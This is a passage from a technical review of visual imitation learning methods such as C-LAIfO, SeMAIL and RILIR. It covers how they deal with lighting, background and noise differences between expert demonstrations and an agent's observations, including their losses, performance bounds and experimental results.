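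The encoder's other source of training is a contrastive loss called *InfoNCE*. C-LAIfO takes a batch of $N$ observations and makes two randomly altered copies of each. If copies $i$ and $j$ come from the same observation, the loss for copy $i$ is

$$-\log \frac{\exp\big(\cos(\tilde z_i, \tilde z_j)\big)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp\big(\cos(\tilde z_i, \tilde z_k)\big)},$$

where the sum runs over all the other copies in the batch. The loss is low when the two copies of an observation have similar embeddings and the embeddings of other observations are different.

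Suppose a batch contains a bright and a dark copy of two pictures, one of the walker standing and one of it slumped. An encoder that responds only to pose gives the two standing copies a similarity of 1. If unrelated embeddings have a similarity of 0, the loss is $-\log\big(e/(e+2)\big) = 0.55$. An encoder that responds only to brightness matches the bright standing walker with the bright slumped one, which gives a loss of 1.55, so training favours the encoder that responds to pose.

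With a video behind the walker, the same loss can favour encoding the background. If the random alterations affect only colour, both copies of a frame still show the same picture from the video. An encoder that responds only to this picture has a loss of 0.55, as low as the pose encoder's. If both frames in the batch show the same pose in front of different pictures, the background encoder's loss is still 0.55, but the pose encoder's rises to 1.10 because it can't distinguish the frames. The contrastive loss trains an encoder to ignore only what the alterations change, and any other difference between frames can help reduce the loss.

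Both of the encoder's losses use only the agent's images. The encoder also processes the expert's frames for the discriminator, but it never trains on them. Unlike DisentanGAIL, this method therefore doesn't require random behaviour collected in the expert environment. But it also means that only the random alterations prepare the encoder for how the expert's scene looks.

### A performance bound and what it assumes

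Giammarino and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse the agent can be than the expert. Let $\rho_\pi(z, z')$ be the distribution of embedding pairs that policy $\pi$ produces, and let $D_{TV}$ be the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If the true reward depends only on the state and the next state, then

$$|J(\pi_E) - J(\pi)| \;\le\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\; D_{TV}\big(\rho_\pi(z,z'),\, \rho_{\pi_E}(z,z')\big),$$

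where $J$ is the discounted return and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in absolute value. If the reward also depends on the action, the bound has another term, which measures how differently the expert and the agent act between the same two embeddings.

The bound is rather weak. C-LAIfO uses $\gamma = 0.99$, so with rewards between 0 and 1 the bound multiplies the distance by 200, while the discounted return can't exceed 100. The bound is therefore informative only when the distance is below ½. To guarantee a return within 10 of the expert's, the distance has to be 0.05 or less.

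The more serious limitation is the assumption behind the proof. With $\bar x$ again standing for the part of an image that both environments share, the proof assumes that

$$\phi(x_{\le t}) = \phi(\bar x_{\le t}),$$

so the embedding depends only on the shared part of the images seen so far. It also assumes that the embedding retains everything those images reveal about the underlying state. An encoder that satisfies both conditions has already solved the visual mismatch. If the backdrop leaks into the embedding, the expert's and agent's pairs may never overlap, and the distance is then 1 for every policy. An encoder that maps every image to the same vector makes the distance 0 for every policy, but it violates the second condition, so the bound doesn't apply. Occlusion also violates the second condition: if a black rectangle hides the walker's legs from the agent, the expert's images contain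 information about the state that the two environments do not share.

The theorem describes what happens if training produces a good encoder, but whether it does has to be tested by experiment. Giammarino and colleagues projected the embeddings onto two dimensions after training under different lighting. C-LAIfO grouped good behaviour from both environments together, while LAIfO did not, with or without augmentation. This is encouraging, but a discriminator uses all the dimensions and may find differences that a two-dimensional plot leaves out.

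### Changes of lighting, colour and background

The main experiments use the DeepMind Control Suite, with an expert that earns a return of 950. The expert and agent scenes differ in lighting, in the look of the robot's body, the floor or the background, or in a combined "full" change. The returns are averages over at least six runs, with standard deviations:

| Change | C-LAIfO | LAIfO with augmentation | DisentanGAIL |
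|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 895 ± 36.6 | 64.6 ± 62.9 | 28.1 ± 8.7 |
| Body | 779 ± 199 | 714 ± 222 | 337 ± 215 |
| Floor | 486 ± 259 | 433 ± 304 | 75.6 ± 59.8 |
| Background | 702 ± 164 | 315 ± 329 | 66.8 ± 53.9 |
| Full | 509 ± 235 | 206 ± 210 | 30.6 ± 13.2 |

PatchAIL, which applies a discriminator directly to the pixels, averaged 18.4 under the lighting change.

LAIfO received the same random alterations as C-LAIfO, so comparing them mostly isolates the effect of the contrastive loss. Under changed lighting, the agent performed nearly as well as the expert with that loss and failed almost completely without it. For the body and the floor, the loss made little difference, and the gaps of 65 and 53 points could easily be due to chance. C-LAIfO's results also vary widely between runs. Under the full change, it averaged only slightly over half the expert's return, with a standard deviation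 of 235, even though it had two million practice steps instead of the one million used in the other tests.

These tests are harder than the ones DisentanGAIL succeeded on earlier, so its low scores don't contradict that success. Giammarino and colleagues attribute C-LAIfO's advantage to using the invariant features for the policy as well as the reward, whereas DisentanGAIL uses them only for the reward. This explanation is plausible, but the methods differ in too many other ways for the comparison to establish it.

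They also removed parts of C-LAIfO one at a time, using two mild changes in lighting:

| Version | Mildest change | Next mildest |
|---|---|---|
| C-LAIfO with brightness alterations | 936 | 808 |
| With every available alteration | 816 | 97 |
| Without alterations | 641 | 113 |
| Without the critic's gradient | 114 | 49 |

In these tests, the agent failed without the critic's gradient, even when the scenes were almost the same. This makes sense because the contrastive loss favors features that distinguish frames, whether or not they matter for the task. However, training through the critic can also preserve distractors that affect the reward.

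The choice of contrastive loss also mattered. BYOL, which does not compare an image with the other images in the batch, averaged 142 and 168 under the two strongest lighting changes, while InfoNCE averaged 768 and 895. BYOL did better under the middle lighting change, averaging 696 against 526, but both standard deviations were over 330, so the difference may well be noise.

### A robot hand with help from the task reward

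Giammarino and colleagues presented C-LAIfO at the robotics conference ICRA in May 2025, with further experiments on Adroit, a simulated robot hand. The agent's reward was the sum of the imitation reward and a sparse reward for the task itself, and its policy received the hand's own sensor readings along with the images. These experiments therefore test whether expert videos can help an agent that already has a true reward, which is an easier problem than learning from the videos alone. The conference results are averages over ten runs:

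| Task and change | Expert | With LAIfO | With C-LAIfO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door, lighting | 170 | 106 ± 75 | 165 ± 5.8 |
| Door, colour | 170 | 96 ± 80 | 160 ± 12 |
| Hammer, lighting | 184 | 181 ± 4.0 | 183 ± 1.4 |
| Hammer, colour | 184 | 103 ± 86 | 178 ± 11 |
| Pen, lighting | 73 | 59 ± 12 | 64 ± 5.6 |
| Pen, colour | 73 | 59 ± 4.8 | 62 ± 6.9 |

DrQ-v2, a standard algorithm that learned from the task reward without videos, scored about −2 on both Door and Hammer, so the videos clearly helped on those tasks. On Pen, it scored 53. LAIfO scored 6 points higher, and C-LAIfO scored 3 to 5 points above LAIfO, a difference of only about one standard error. When an agent can learn most of a task from the task reward alone, a better imitation reward can't improve its score much.

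The six results in the conference table's LAIfO column appear in the preprint as C-LAIfO's, with the same standard deviations, and this discrepancy is unexplained. The two labels can't both be right, so C-LAIfO's advantage over LAIfO on Door and Hammer is less certain than the conference table suggests. The Control Suite results are the same in both versions.

### Someone has to choose the alterations

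C-LAIfO requires an engineer to know what the encoder should ignore. Giammarino and colleagues used brightness alterations for the lighting change and colour alterations for the other mismatches. They acknowledge that relying on well-chosen alterations is a main limitation, and that alterations are hard to design for some mismatches.

The fall from 808 to 97 shows that using every alteration at once is not a safe default. The full set included horizontal and vertical flips, colour changes and cropping. A vertical flip treats a walker's upright and upside-down poses as the same, but the task depends on telling them apart. Giammarino and colleagues suggest that general alterations might still work with more training, but they stopped these runs after a million steps.

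Random brightness changes easily prepare an encoder for different lighting because a single number describes much of the variation. To prepare it for a video background in the same way, the alterations would have to replace the background and leave the walker intact, so the engineer would need to know which pixels belong to the walker, at least during training. A program that could identify those pixels reliably could also delete the background from the discriminator's input, which would remove much of the original problem.

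The engineer only has to know what sort of difference to expect, not its exact value. Randomly varying the brightness, for example, worked for five different lighting levels without anyone measuring them. A robotics team that records its demonstrations in a simulator may well know that lighting and colour will differ in the real workspace, but it is much less likely to anticipate a person walking through the picture.

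### Replacing the chosen alterations

Several later methods avoid hand-picked alterations. *Domain-Invariant Per-Frame Feature Extraction for Cross-Domain Imitation Learning with Visual Observations* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) returned to learning from data. Its method, DIFF-IL, has one encoder for both environments and a separate decoder for each, which reconstructs the image from the embedding. A discriminator learns to identify the environment from a single frame's embedding, and the encoder learns to prevent this. Since each decoder can learn the fixed appearance of its own environment, the embedding needs to contain only what varies, such as pose. DIFF-IL then applies the same idea to sequences of four frames, and gives higher rewards for frames that resemble later stages of the demonstrations.

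DIFF-IL and the more recent *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model* (2026) need recordings of random behaviour from both environments. The engineer no longer has to specify how the environments differ, but must have access to the expert environment or to someone who recorded random behaviour there in addition to the demonstrations.

When a two-legged walker was the expert and a running robot called the cheetah was the learner, DIFF-IL achieved a return of 4.5, compared with 1.4 for third-person imitation and 0.06 for DisentanGAIL. These returns measure forward speed. The results are impressive, but they address a different problem from visual distractors, because Kim and colleagues chose robots with different bodies and dynamics instead of simple changes in colour or viewpoint. A video background would put two parts of DIFF-IL in conflict. Because the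 background keeps changing, the decoder can reconstruct it only if the encoder includes it in the features, but including it also helps the discriminator identify the environment.

Ramazzina, Giammarino and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, need neither chosen alterations nor random recordings. They criticise C-LAIfO for requiring prior knowledge of the mismatch, and replace the images with a record of changes in brightness, similar to the output of an *event camera*. If $L_t$ is the logarithm of a pixel's brightness at time $t$, the new image contains

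$$\begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } L_t - L_{t-1} \ge C, \\ -1 & \text{if } L_t - L_{t-1} \le -C, \\ \;\;\,0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

for a fixed threshold $C$. The rest of the method, called Eb-LAIfO, is LAIfO applied to these event images.

The logarithm makes the events insensitive to uniform dimming. If a passing leg changes a pixel from 0.5 to 0.6, the logarithm rises by 0.18. At half the brightness, the pixel goes from 0.25 to 0.30 and the logarithm again rises by 0.18. But if haze adds 0.3 to the original values, the pixel goes from 0.8 to 0.9 and the logarithm rises by only 0.12, too little to trigger an event at a threshold of 0.15. Ramazzina and colleagues' argument for invariance therefore depends on any added constant being small compared with the pixel's brightness.

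Eb-LAIfO still assumes that distractors are properties like lighting, colour and texture, which stay fixed while the robot moves. With a fixed camera, a robot that stops moving would vanish from the event images, so Ramazzina and colleagues compare each pixel with its diagonal neighbour in the previous frame. This keeps the robot's outline visible, but it also reveals sharp edges in a still background.

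Noise that changes from frame to frame is a bigger problem, because the method responds to change. If white noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 were added to pixels of brightness 0.5, roughly 60% of the pixels would cross a threshold of 0.15 at every step, even if nothing moved. A video behind the walker would also produce events wherever it changed enough, while the plain backdrop in the demonstrations would produce almost none.

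## Modelling the robot and the background separately (SeMAIL)

The walker and the video behind it both change from frame to frame, but only the walker responds to the agent's actions. *SeMAIL* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses this difference to separate the two. It trains one predictive model for the part of the picture that responds to actions and another for the rest, and computes the reward from the first part alone. The method doesn't require choosing image alterations or recording random behaviour in the expert environment, but the demonstrations must include the expert's actions.

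### One model for the whole picture

SeMAIL extends V-MAIL, which Rafailov, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning using Variational Models*, developed for scenes without added distractors. V-MAIL learns to predict what happens next in terms of short vectors called *latents*. An encoder $q$ computes the current latent $z_t$ from the image $o_t$, the previous latent and the previous action. A transition model predicts $z_t$ without the image, and a decoder rebuilds the image from $z_t$. Training maximises

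$$\sum_t \Big[ \log p(o_t \mid z_t) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t \mid o_t, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\big) \Big].$$

The first term rewards accurate images. The second, a Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the image changes the prediction, so it penalises latents that are hard to predict.

The policy is trained inside this model. The transition model generates an imagined sequence of latents, the discriminator compares these latents and the imagined actions with the expert's, and the reward at each step is $\log D$. This training uses no real environment steps, and the imagined data always come from the current policy, unlike the data in DAC's replay buffer. V-MAIL came close to expert performance on four of five tasks, with ten demonstrations per task.

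Rafailov and colleagues warn that training on image prediction may make the method vulnerable to adversarial visual perturbations. An ordinary background video can interfere for a similar reason. If the walker covers 5% of the pixels, the same error per pixel produces a total error 19 times larger over the background than over the walker. The latents therefore encode the video in detail, and the discriminator takes those latents as input.

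### Two models and a mask

Wan and colleagues split the latent into a task part $z^+$ and a background part $z^-$. Their *action-conditioned transition* assumption is that the two evolve independently and that actions affect only the first:

$$p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) = p(z_t^+ \mid z_{t-1}^+, a_{t-1})\; p(z_t^- \mid z_{t-1}^-).$$

Each part has its own encoder, transition model and decoder. The decoders produce two pictures, $\hat o^+$ and $\hat o^-$, and a mask with a value $m_i$ for each pixel $i$. The rebuilt pixel is

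$$\hat o_i = \hat o_i^- + m_i\,\big(\hat o_i^+ - \hat o_i^-\big),$$

so where the mask is near 1, the pixel comes from the action-driven model.

The penalty on hard-to-predict latents helps to put the robot in $z^+$. Suppose a leg moves left or right depending on the action, and both are equally common. The action-free model of $z^-$ can't predict which way the leg will move, so representing the movement there adds one bit per step to the penalty. The action-driven model of $z^+$ can predict the movement from the action, so representing it there adds nothing. But if a car crosses the background at a steady speed, either model can predict it, because the action-driven model can ignore the actions. Giving actions only to the model of $z^+$ therefore keeps the robot out of $z^-$, but the background video can still end up in $z^+$.

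To encourage $z^-$ to hold the scenery, SeMAIL uses a *background-only reconstruction* term, $\lambda \log p(o_t \mid z_t^-)$, which trains an additional decoder to rebuild the whole image from $z^-$ alone. Once $z^-$ contains the scenery, repeating it in $z^+$ does little to improve reconstruction. SeMAIL takes this term from TIA, the method of *Learning Task Informed Abstractions* (2021), which uses the true reward to separate the task from the distractors. The term works best when the robot is a small part of the picture, since rebuilding the whole image also encourages $z^-$ to represent the robot. Its weight $\lambda$ ranged from 0.25 to 2 across tasks, and an engineer without the true reward would have no obvious way to choose it.

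The separation can also weaken as the robot's behaviour becomes regular. If the robot always takes the same action in the same pose, the pose alone predicts the next movement, and knowing the action doesn't improve the prediction. SeMAIL adds random noise to the agent's actions for exploration, which should also reduce this problem.

The discriminator receives only $z^+$ and the action, and the policy acts on $z^+$ alone. Both models train on the agent's recordings and the expert's. When Wan and colleagues left out the expert's recordings, the return on the Walker Walk task fell from 900 to 63. They argue that expert data fit the assumption especially well because distractors don't affect an expert's actions. A simpler possibility is that an encoder never trained on expert behaviour gives the discriminator poor latents for it.

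### When the expert and agent share their videos

In the first experiment, the expert and agent performed five Control Suite tasks in front of the same greyscale driving videos. A sixth task, Car Racing, kept its original images. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of final returns over four runs. In "Actions in both", the background model also receives the actions, and "No background term" omits the background-only reconstruction.

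| Task | Expert | SeMAIL | No background term | Actions in both | V-MAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk | 965 | 900 ± 58 | 94 ± 16 | 125 ± 14 | 315 ± 296 |
| Walker Run | 540 | 463 ± 43 | 338 ± 15 | 100 ± 7 | 155 ± 74 |
| Cheetah Run | 630 | 218 ± 126 | 73 ± 6 | 72 ± 4 | 75 ± 49 |
| Finger Spin | 332 | 161 ± 69 | 23 ± 5 | 31 ± 4 | 3 ± 5 |
| Hopper Hop | 263 | 91 ± 76 | 19 ± 2 | 66 ± 9 | 0.2 ± 1 |
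| Car Racing | 936 | 901 ± 20 | 943 ± 2 | 24 ± 36 | 538 ± 228 |

SeMAIL had a higher average return than V-MAIL on every task. Wan and colleagues describe its performance as near-expert, which is fair for the two walker tasks and Car Racing. On the other three tasks, its return was between a third and a half of the expert's.

The reconstructed images show the failures expected from the cost argument. When both models received actions, they swapped roles, and the task picture contained no task information. Without the background term, the task picture showed the robot and some of the background.

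The same videos play behind the expert and the agent, so this experiment has no visual mismatch, but V-MAIL still failed on most tasks. Its latents may have encoded the video at the expense of the robot, or its discriminator may have memorised which video frames appeared in the ten demonstrations, much as GAIL's discriminator memorised block positions in the TRAIL experiments. The videos are greyscale and the robots are coloured, which may also have made it easier for SeMAIL to separate them.

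### When their videos do not overlap

For the second experiment, Wan and colleagues trained the expert in front of eight driving videos and the agent in front of eight others. The scores give the highest return reached, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert 1:

| Method | Walker Run | Cheetah Run | Finger Spin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeMAIL | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| SeMAIL, no background term | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
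| SeMAIL, actions in both | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| V-MAIL | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| DisentanGAIL | 0.27 | 0.19 | 1.47 |

SeMAIL did far better than V-MAIL on Cheetah Run and Finger Spin, and moderately better on Walker Run. This is good evidence that separating the models helps when the backgrounds differ. But the demonstrations still had videos in the background, so the experiment doesn't test clean demonstrations like those of the walker in front of a plain backdrop.

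SeMAIL seems to have done better on two tasks after the mismatch made them harder. On the same scale, its final returns in the first experiment were about 0.85 on Walker Run, at most 0.35 on Cheetah Run and 0.48 on Finger Spin. The scores probably rose because the second experiment reports the best return instead of the final one. This makes the second experiment's scores optimistic, like DisentanGAIL's in its original tests, so comparing the two experiments can't show how much the mismatch lowers returns.

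The result without the background term is also puzzling, because this version scored more than twice as much as the full method on Walker Run. Wan and colleagues suggest that its task model kept more information about the image, which may help when backgrounds differ. But extra information about the background should make it easier for the discriminator to distinguish the agent from the expert. Alternatively, the background term may have caused $z^-$ to encode part of the walker, since a regular running gait is fairly predictable without the actions. Neither explanation accounts for Cheetah Run, where removing the term more than halved the score.

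DisentanGAIL, which limits how much its features reveal about the environment, outscored the expert on Finger Spin by 47%. It had an advantage over the other methods. Its policy received the physical state, as in Cetin and Celiktutan's original design, so the videos could corrupt only its reward. The expert, which had learned from distracting images, was also far from perfect, earning only 332 out of a possible 1,000 in the first experiment.

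*AD3* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) confirms that there was room to improve on this expert. Its agent, trained on Finger Spin with the true reward and driving videos in the background, achieved an average return of 491. If the expert was equally good in both of SeMAIL's experiments, DisentanGAIL's score of 1.47 corresponds to a return of about 487. DisentanGAIL's reward was clearly useful on this task, but the score doesn't show that it handles distracting images better than SeMAIL does.

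Wan and colleagues also found that, on Cheetah Run with different videos, the discriminator gave V-MAIL's imagined behaviour a probability near zero of being the expert's, and SeMAIL's a probability near 0.5. A score of 0.5 could also mean that the latents contained nothing useful, but the images reconstructed from SeMAIL's task latents showed the cheetah's body and little else, while those from V-MAIL's latents showed the whole scene.

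Wan and colleagues conclude that V-MAIL's agent received almost no positive training signal. But a near-zero $D$ doesn't by itself make a reward of $\log D$ uninformative. In the earlier example, where the background contributes −8 to the discriminator's score and the pose contributes ±1, $\log D$ is −7.001 for the good pose and −9.000 for the bad one. The more likely problem is that a discriminator that can already rely on the background learns very little about the pose.

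### A theorem that assumes one camera

Wan and colleagues support their method with Theorem 4.1, which states that

$$D_f\big(\rho_\pi(o,a) \,\|\, \rho_E(o,a)\big) \;\le\; D_f\big(\rho_\pi(s,a) \,\|\, \rho_E(s,a)\big) \;\le\; D_f\big(\rho_\pi(z^+,a) \,\|\, \rho_E(z^+,a)\big).$$

Here $\rho_\pi$ and $\rho_E$ are the agent's and expert's distributions, $s$ is the true state, and $D_f$ is any divergence from a family that includes the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If the theorem holds, an agent that matches the expert's task latents also matches the expert's images.

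An agent that imitates the expert perfectly visits the same physical states and takes the same actions, so the middle divergence is zero, and by the theorem the left one must be zero too. But if the expert and the agent perform in front of different videos, their images never match, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them is at its maximum, $\log 2$. The theorem therefore can't apply to the second experiment.

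The first inequality comes from Rafailov and colleagues, whose proof uses a single observation function $\mathcal{U}(x \mid s)$ for both expert and agent. Two distributions can't become easier to tell apart when they pass through the same random process, but they can when they pass through different ones, $\mathcal{U}_E$ and $\mathcal{U}_L$.

If the video is counted as part of the state $s$, one observation function is enough, but the second inequality can still fail. The expert's and agent's states never overlap, so the middle divergence is at its maximum, while the right one can still be zero. The proof of this inequality assumes that the expert and agent have the same distribution of backgrounds, $P(z^- \mid z^+)$, and cancels it. That assumption is reasonable when they share their videos, but it is false here because they don't.

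A useful part of the argument survives, because the true reward depends on the physical state and the action, and the images don't matter to it. Rafailov and colleagues prove that

$$|J(\pi_E) - J(\pi)| \;\le\; \frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\, D_{TV}\big(\hat\rho_\pi(s,a),\, \rho_E(s,a)\big) + \frac{\alpha R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\hat\rho_\pi$ is the agent's distribution inside the learned model and $\alpha$ is the model's largest prediction error. Suppose that a given task latent implies the same probabilities for the physical state in both environments. The divergence between states is then no greater than the divergence between task latents, so matching the latents limits the loss of return without any claim about images.

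Like the proof for C-LAIfO, this condition assumes an encoder that has already solved the visual mismatch. The model also has to be very accurate, because with SeMAIL's $\gamma$ of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, a prediction error of 0.01 makes the last term 100, the maximum possible discounted return.

### Distractors that move with the robot, and targets that don't

SeMAIL treats whatever the agent controls as relevant, so the robot's shadow belongs in $z^+$. If the demonstrations have different lighting, the discriminator can use the shadow to recognise the agent. The same goes for an irrelevant object that the arm knocks over, or scenery that slides past a moving camera. The driving videos don't test this, because the agent's actions don't affect them.

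The opposite mistake, treating something the task depends on as background, can make the task impossible. In Reacher, perfectly separating the robot from the background would put the target in $z^-$, so neither the policy nor the discriminator would receive its position. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that a distractor can become relevant, and suggest giving the policy a short history of that distractor's states, but this requires knowing which distractor to include.

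Methods that learn from the true reward can avoid this mistake. In one test, TIA's task model kept both the block the agent controlled and the goal it had to reach. *Iso-Dream* (2022) separates controllable from uncontrollable movement but uses both to make decisions, so a self-driving car can anticipate other vehicles.

Jha, Lukas and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDreamer*, divide the latent into four groups, according to whether the agent controls the information and whether the information helps predict the reward. The earlier Denoised MDP also distinguishes four types of information, but treats information as useful only if it is both controllable and related to reward. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) criticises Denoised MDP for tending to overlook uncontrollable factors that affect the reward.

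An imitating agent has no true reward to guide the separation. Wan and colleagues tried using the discriminator's output instead, but the return on Walker Run was only 50, compared with 29 for random actions. They describe a vicious circle in which poor rewards lead to poor latents, which lead to worse rewards.

A distractor that looks like the robot is also hard to remove. Wang and colleagues, some of whom also worked on SeMAIL, put a recording of a second robot of the same kind behind the one the agent controlled. When the background model was action-free, meaning that it received no actions, the task latent still included both robots. When it received the second robot's actual actions, it separated the two almost perfectly, and AD3 did about as well by inferring those actions from the images. The experiment didn't test the complete SeMAIL method, because the agents learned from the true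 reward and the action-free version had no background-only reconstruction. Wang and colleagues argue, however, that additional losses of this kind are unstable and unsuitable for distractors that look like the robot.

Occlusion is another limit. *CF-JEPA* (2026), which also separates controllable from uncontrollable information, reports that the separation works well for irrelevant background pixels and noise, but not when something hides the task itself. Learning to predict images also takes a lot of practice, and Li and colleagues found SeMAIL less efficient than other methods when the visual changes were mild.

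### Noise in the demonstrations instead

*DIDA* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) studies the reverse problem, in which the demonstrations are noisy and the agent's observations are clean. This is easier in one respect, because the noise can distort the reward but doesn't obscure the observations the policy acts on.

DIDA trains an encoder with two discriminators. One judges behaviour. The other is trained to recognise noisy data, and its gradient is reversed so that the encoder learns to prevent this, as in third-person imitation. DIDA also needs examples of noisy data that don't show expert behaviour. Huang and colleagues make these by shuffling the order of the noisy demonstrations, so that successive states no longer follow from one another, instead of recording random actions in the expert environment. Third-person imitation worked about equally well with either kind of data. Shuffling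 would probably work badly for the standing walker, because frames of a walker that stays upright look much the same in any order.

The tests used physical measurements from two simulated robots, Hopper and Swimmer, rather than images. With Gaussian noise in the demonstrations, DIDA scored 2,284 on Hopper, compared with 455 for GAIL, 90 for behaviour cloning and 1,814 for the expert. On Swimmer it scored 72, compared with 44 for GAIL and 123 for the expert. The Hopper results are erratic, since DIDA scored only 1,311 with clean demonstrations, and each figure comes from three trials with a standard deviation of at least several hundred. Huang and colleagues considered only fixed linear distortions of the state and left time-varying noise to future work, so the results are little evidence of how DIDA would handle video backgrounds.

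## Comparing states by the actions that connect them (RILIR)

SeMAIL predicts the next image from the action. *Inverse dynamics* instead predicts the action from two successive images, so no network has to learn to reproduce the scenery. Li and colleagues built their method RILIR on this idea and published it in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2024. As in the running example, the expert performs in a clean scene, and the agent practises in one with white noise, random masks or changing backgrounds.

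### Predicting the action between two frames

If the walker's knee is straight in one frame and bent in the next, the two frames reveal roughly how the motor pushed. The video behind the walker reveals nothing about it. RILIR's encoder $\phi$ turns each frame $o_t$ into an embedding, and a second network $f$ predicts the action $a_t$ from the embeddings of that frame and the next. Training minimises the squared error

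$$\big(f(\phi(o_t), \phi(o_{t+1})) - a_t\big)^2$$

over pairs of frames from both the demonstrations and the agent's practice.

The practice frames give RILIR training labels for noisy images. Behaviour cloning lacks these because it needs the expert's actions, and the expert never performed in the noisy scene. Inverse dynamics needs only the action the agent took, which is in the agent's own log, and the label is correct even when the action is clumsy. The encoder therefore gets correct labels even while the reward is still poor, which should help it avoid the vicious circle that Wan and colleagues described.

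Using the same network $f$ for both scenes encourages the encoder to represent the same movement in the same way in both, although the loss does not require this.

Ortiz and colleagues provide some independent evidence about such features. They froze several trained encoders and tried to recover both the image and the physical state from the embeddings. Encoders trained by inverse dynamics or cloning had discarded the background and the robot's colour, and their embeddings allowed the most accurate recovery of the physical state. Encoders that preserved the image well led to worse policies. But in the locomotion tasks, a policy cloned from inverse dynamics features only matched one cloned directly from images. The recordings with distractors also contained the expert's actions, so cloning alone could teach a policy to ignore the distractors. Cloning can't do this with clean demonstrations,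 so inverse dynamics has more room to help there.

Li and colleagues also train the encoder through the critics, so that the embedding is useful for choosing actions as well as for recognising them. RILIR uses TD3, a reinforcement learning algorithm with two critics $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, and adds to the loss

$$\sum_{i=1,2}\Big(r_t + \gamma \min_{j=1,2} \hat Q_j\big(\phi(o_{t+1}), a_{t+1}\big) - Q_i\big(\phi(o_t), a_t\big)\Big)^2 ,$$

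where $r_t$ is the imitation reward, $a_{t+1}$ is the policy's next action with a little random noise, and the hats mark older copies of the critics. This part uses only practice data. It also brings back a familiar risk, because a critic that has to predict a reward corrupted by the background needs information about the background.

### Two rewards from the same embeddings

RILIR's reward has two parts. One is the optimal transport reward used in ROT, with cosine costs between embeddings and the Sinkhorn algorithm to find the matching. When there are several demonstrations, both methods use only the one nearest to the agent's episode. Li and colleagues object that the other demonstrations may contain moments much closer to what the agent just did. They therefore add a discriminator that judges single embeddings together with their actions and trains on all the demonstrations. The total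 is

$$R = R_{\text{transport}} + \eta\, R_{\text{discriminator}} ,$$

with a weight $\eta$ that an engineer has to set.

The transport reward and the discriminator reward can differ greatly in size. In an episode of 1,000 frames, each frame gets a thousandth of the transport plan's total weight, so an average transport cost of 0.1 gives a reward of −0.0001 per frame. If the discriminator reward is $-\log(1-D)$, it equals 0.69 when the discriminator assigns equal probability to both classes ($D = ½$). Unless the program rescales the transport reward first, $\eta$ has to compensate for a factor of several thousand.

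The encoder keeps changing during training, so the same behaviour could earn different rewards at different times. RILIR computes its rewards with a separate copy of the encoder and refreshes that copy only at fixed intervals. Haldar and colleagues also use a separate copy for ROT's rewards, but they move it slightly towards the current encoder at every update.

### One round of training

Before practice starts, behaviour cloning on the clean demonstrations provides an initial policy. A round of training then goes roughly as follows, though a program may interleave the steps differently:

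1. The agent performs an episode in the noisy scene, with some random noise added to its actions for exploration, and stores the frames and actions.
2. The slowly updated encoder embeds the agent's frames and the expert's. The Sinkhorn algorithm matches the episode to each demonstration, and the closest match gives every frame its transport reward.
3. The discriminator scores each embedding with its action, and the agent adds the weighted result to the reward.
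4. The encoder, the inverse dynamics network and the critics train on the combined loss, using practice data for all of it and expert data for the action predictions.
5. The discriminator trains to separate the expert's embeddings and actions from the agent's.
6. The policy shifts towards actions that the critics value more highly.
7. After a fixed number of steps, the current encoder replaces the slowly updated one.

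In the running example, the cloned walker may fall over immediately because it has never encountered a video background. Its frames are still useful in step 4, since they show what various joint movements look like in front of the video. If this makes the embedding less sensitive to the background, the rewards in the next round will depend more on the walker's pose.

### The sign of the discriminator reward

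The discriminator reward printed in the paper does not fit the loss printed with it. RILIR's discriminator minimises

$$L_D = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\log D(z, a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}\big[\log\big(1 - D(z, a)\big)\big],$$

where $z$ is an embedding. This pushes $D$ towards 1 for the expert and towards 0 for the agent. The printed reward is $-\log D$, which is largest where $D$ is smallest. An expert-like moment with $D = 0.8$ would earn 0.22, and a poor one with $D = 0.1$ would earn 2.30, so the agent would learn to behave unlike the expert.

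Either of two rewards would be consistent with this loss:

$$R_{\text{discriminator}} = \log D(z,a) \quad\text{or}\quad R_{\text{discriminator}} = -\log\big(1 - D(z,a)\big).$$

For the same two moments, $\log D$ gives rewards of −0.22 and −2.30, and $-\log(1-D)$ gives 1.61 and 0.11. *Injective State-Image Mapping facilitates Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) combines a loss of the same form with $-\log(1-D)$, and *Visual Imitation Learning with Patch Rewards* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2023) lists both rewards as standard choices. With a visual mismatch, $\log D$ is the safer choice, because $-\log(1-D)$ is almost flat once the discriminator correctly classifies every agent frame.

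The error may come from mixing two conventions. In Ho and Ermon's original description of GAIL, $D$ is the probability that the data came from the agent, which makes $-\log D$ the correct reward. Li and colleagues posted only one version of the preprint, in October 2023, and it contains the inconsistent formulas. The inconsistency is probably only a misprint, since their agents learned faster with the discriminator reward than without it, and a reward with the wrong sign should have slowed them down. But anyone who programs RILIR from the printed formulas would get an agent that avoids the expert's behaviour.

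### Noise, masks and changing backgrounds

Li and colleagues first used two DeepMind Control Suite tasks, Walker Stand and Cartpole Swingup, in which a cart must swing a pole upright and balance it. The demonstrations were always clean. For each task, agents practised in four environments: one clean, one with white noise, one with random masks over the image, and one with the changing backgrounds of the Distracting Control Suite's easy version. A further experiment used random masks on two Control Suite tasks and two Meta-World manipulation tasks. The main results are learning curves, each averaged over three runs.

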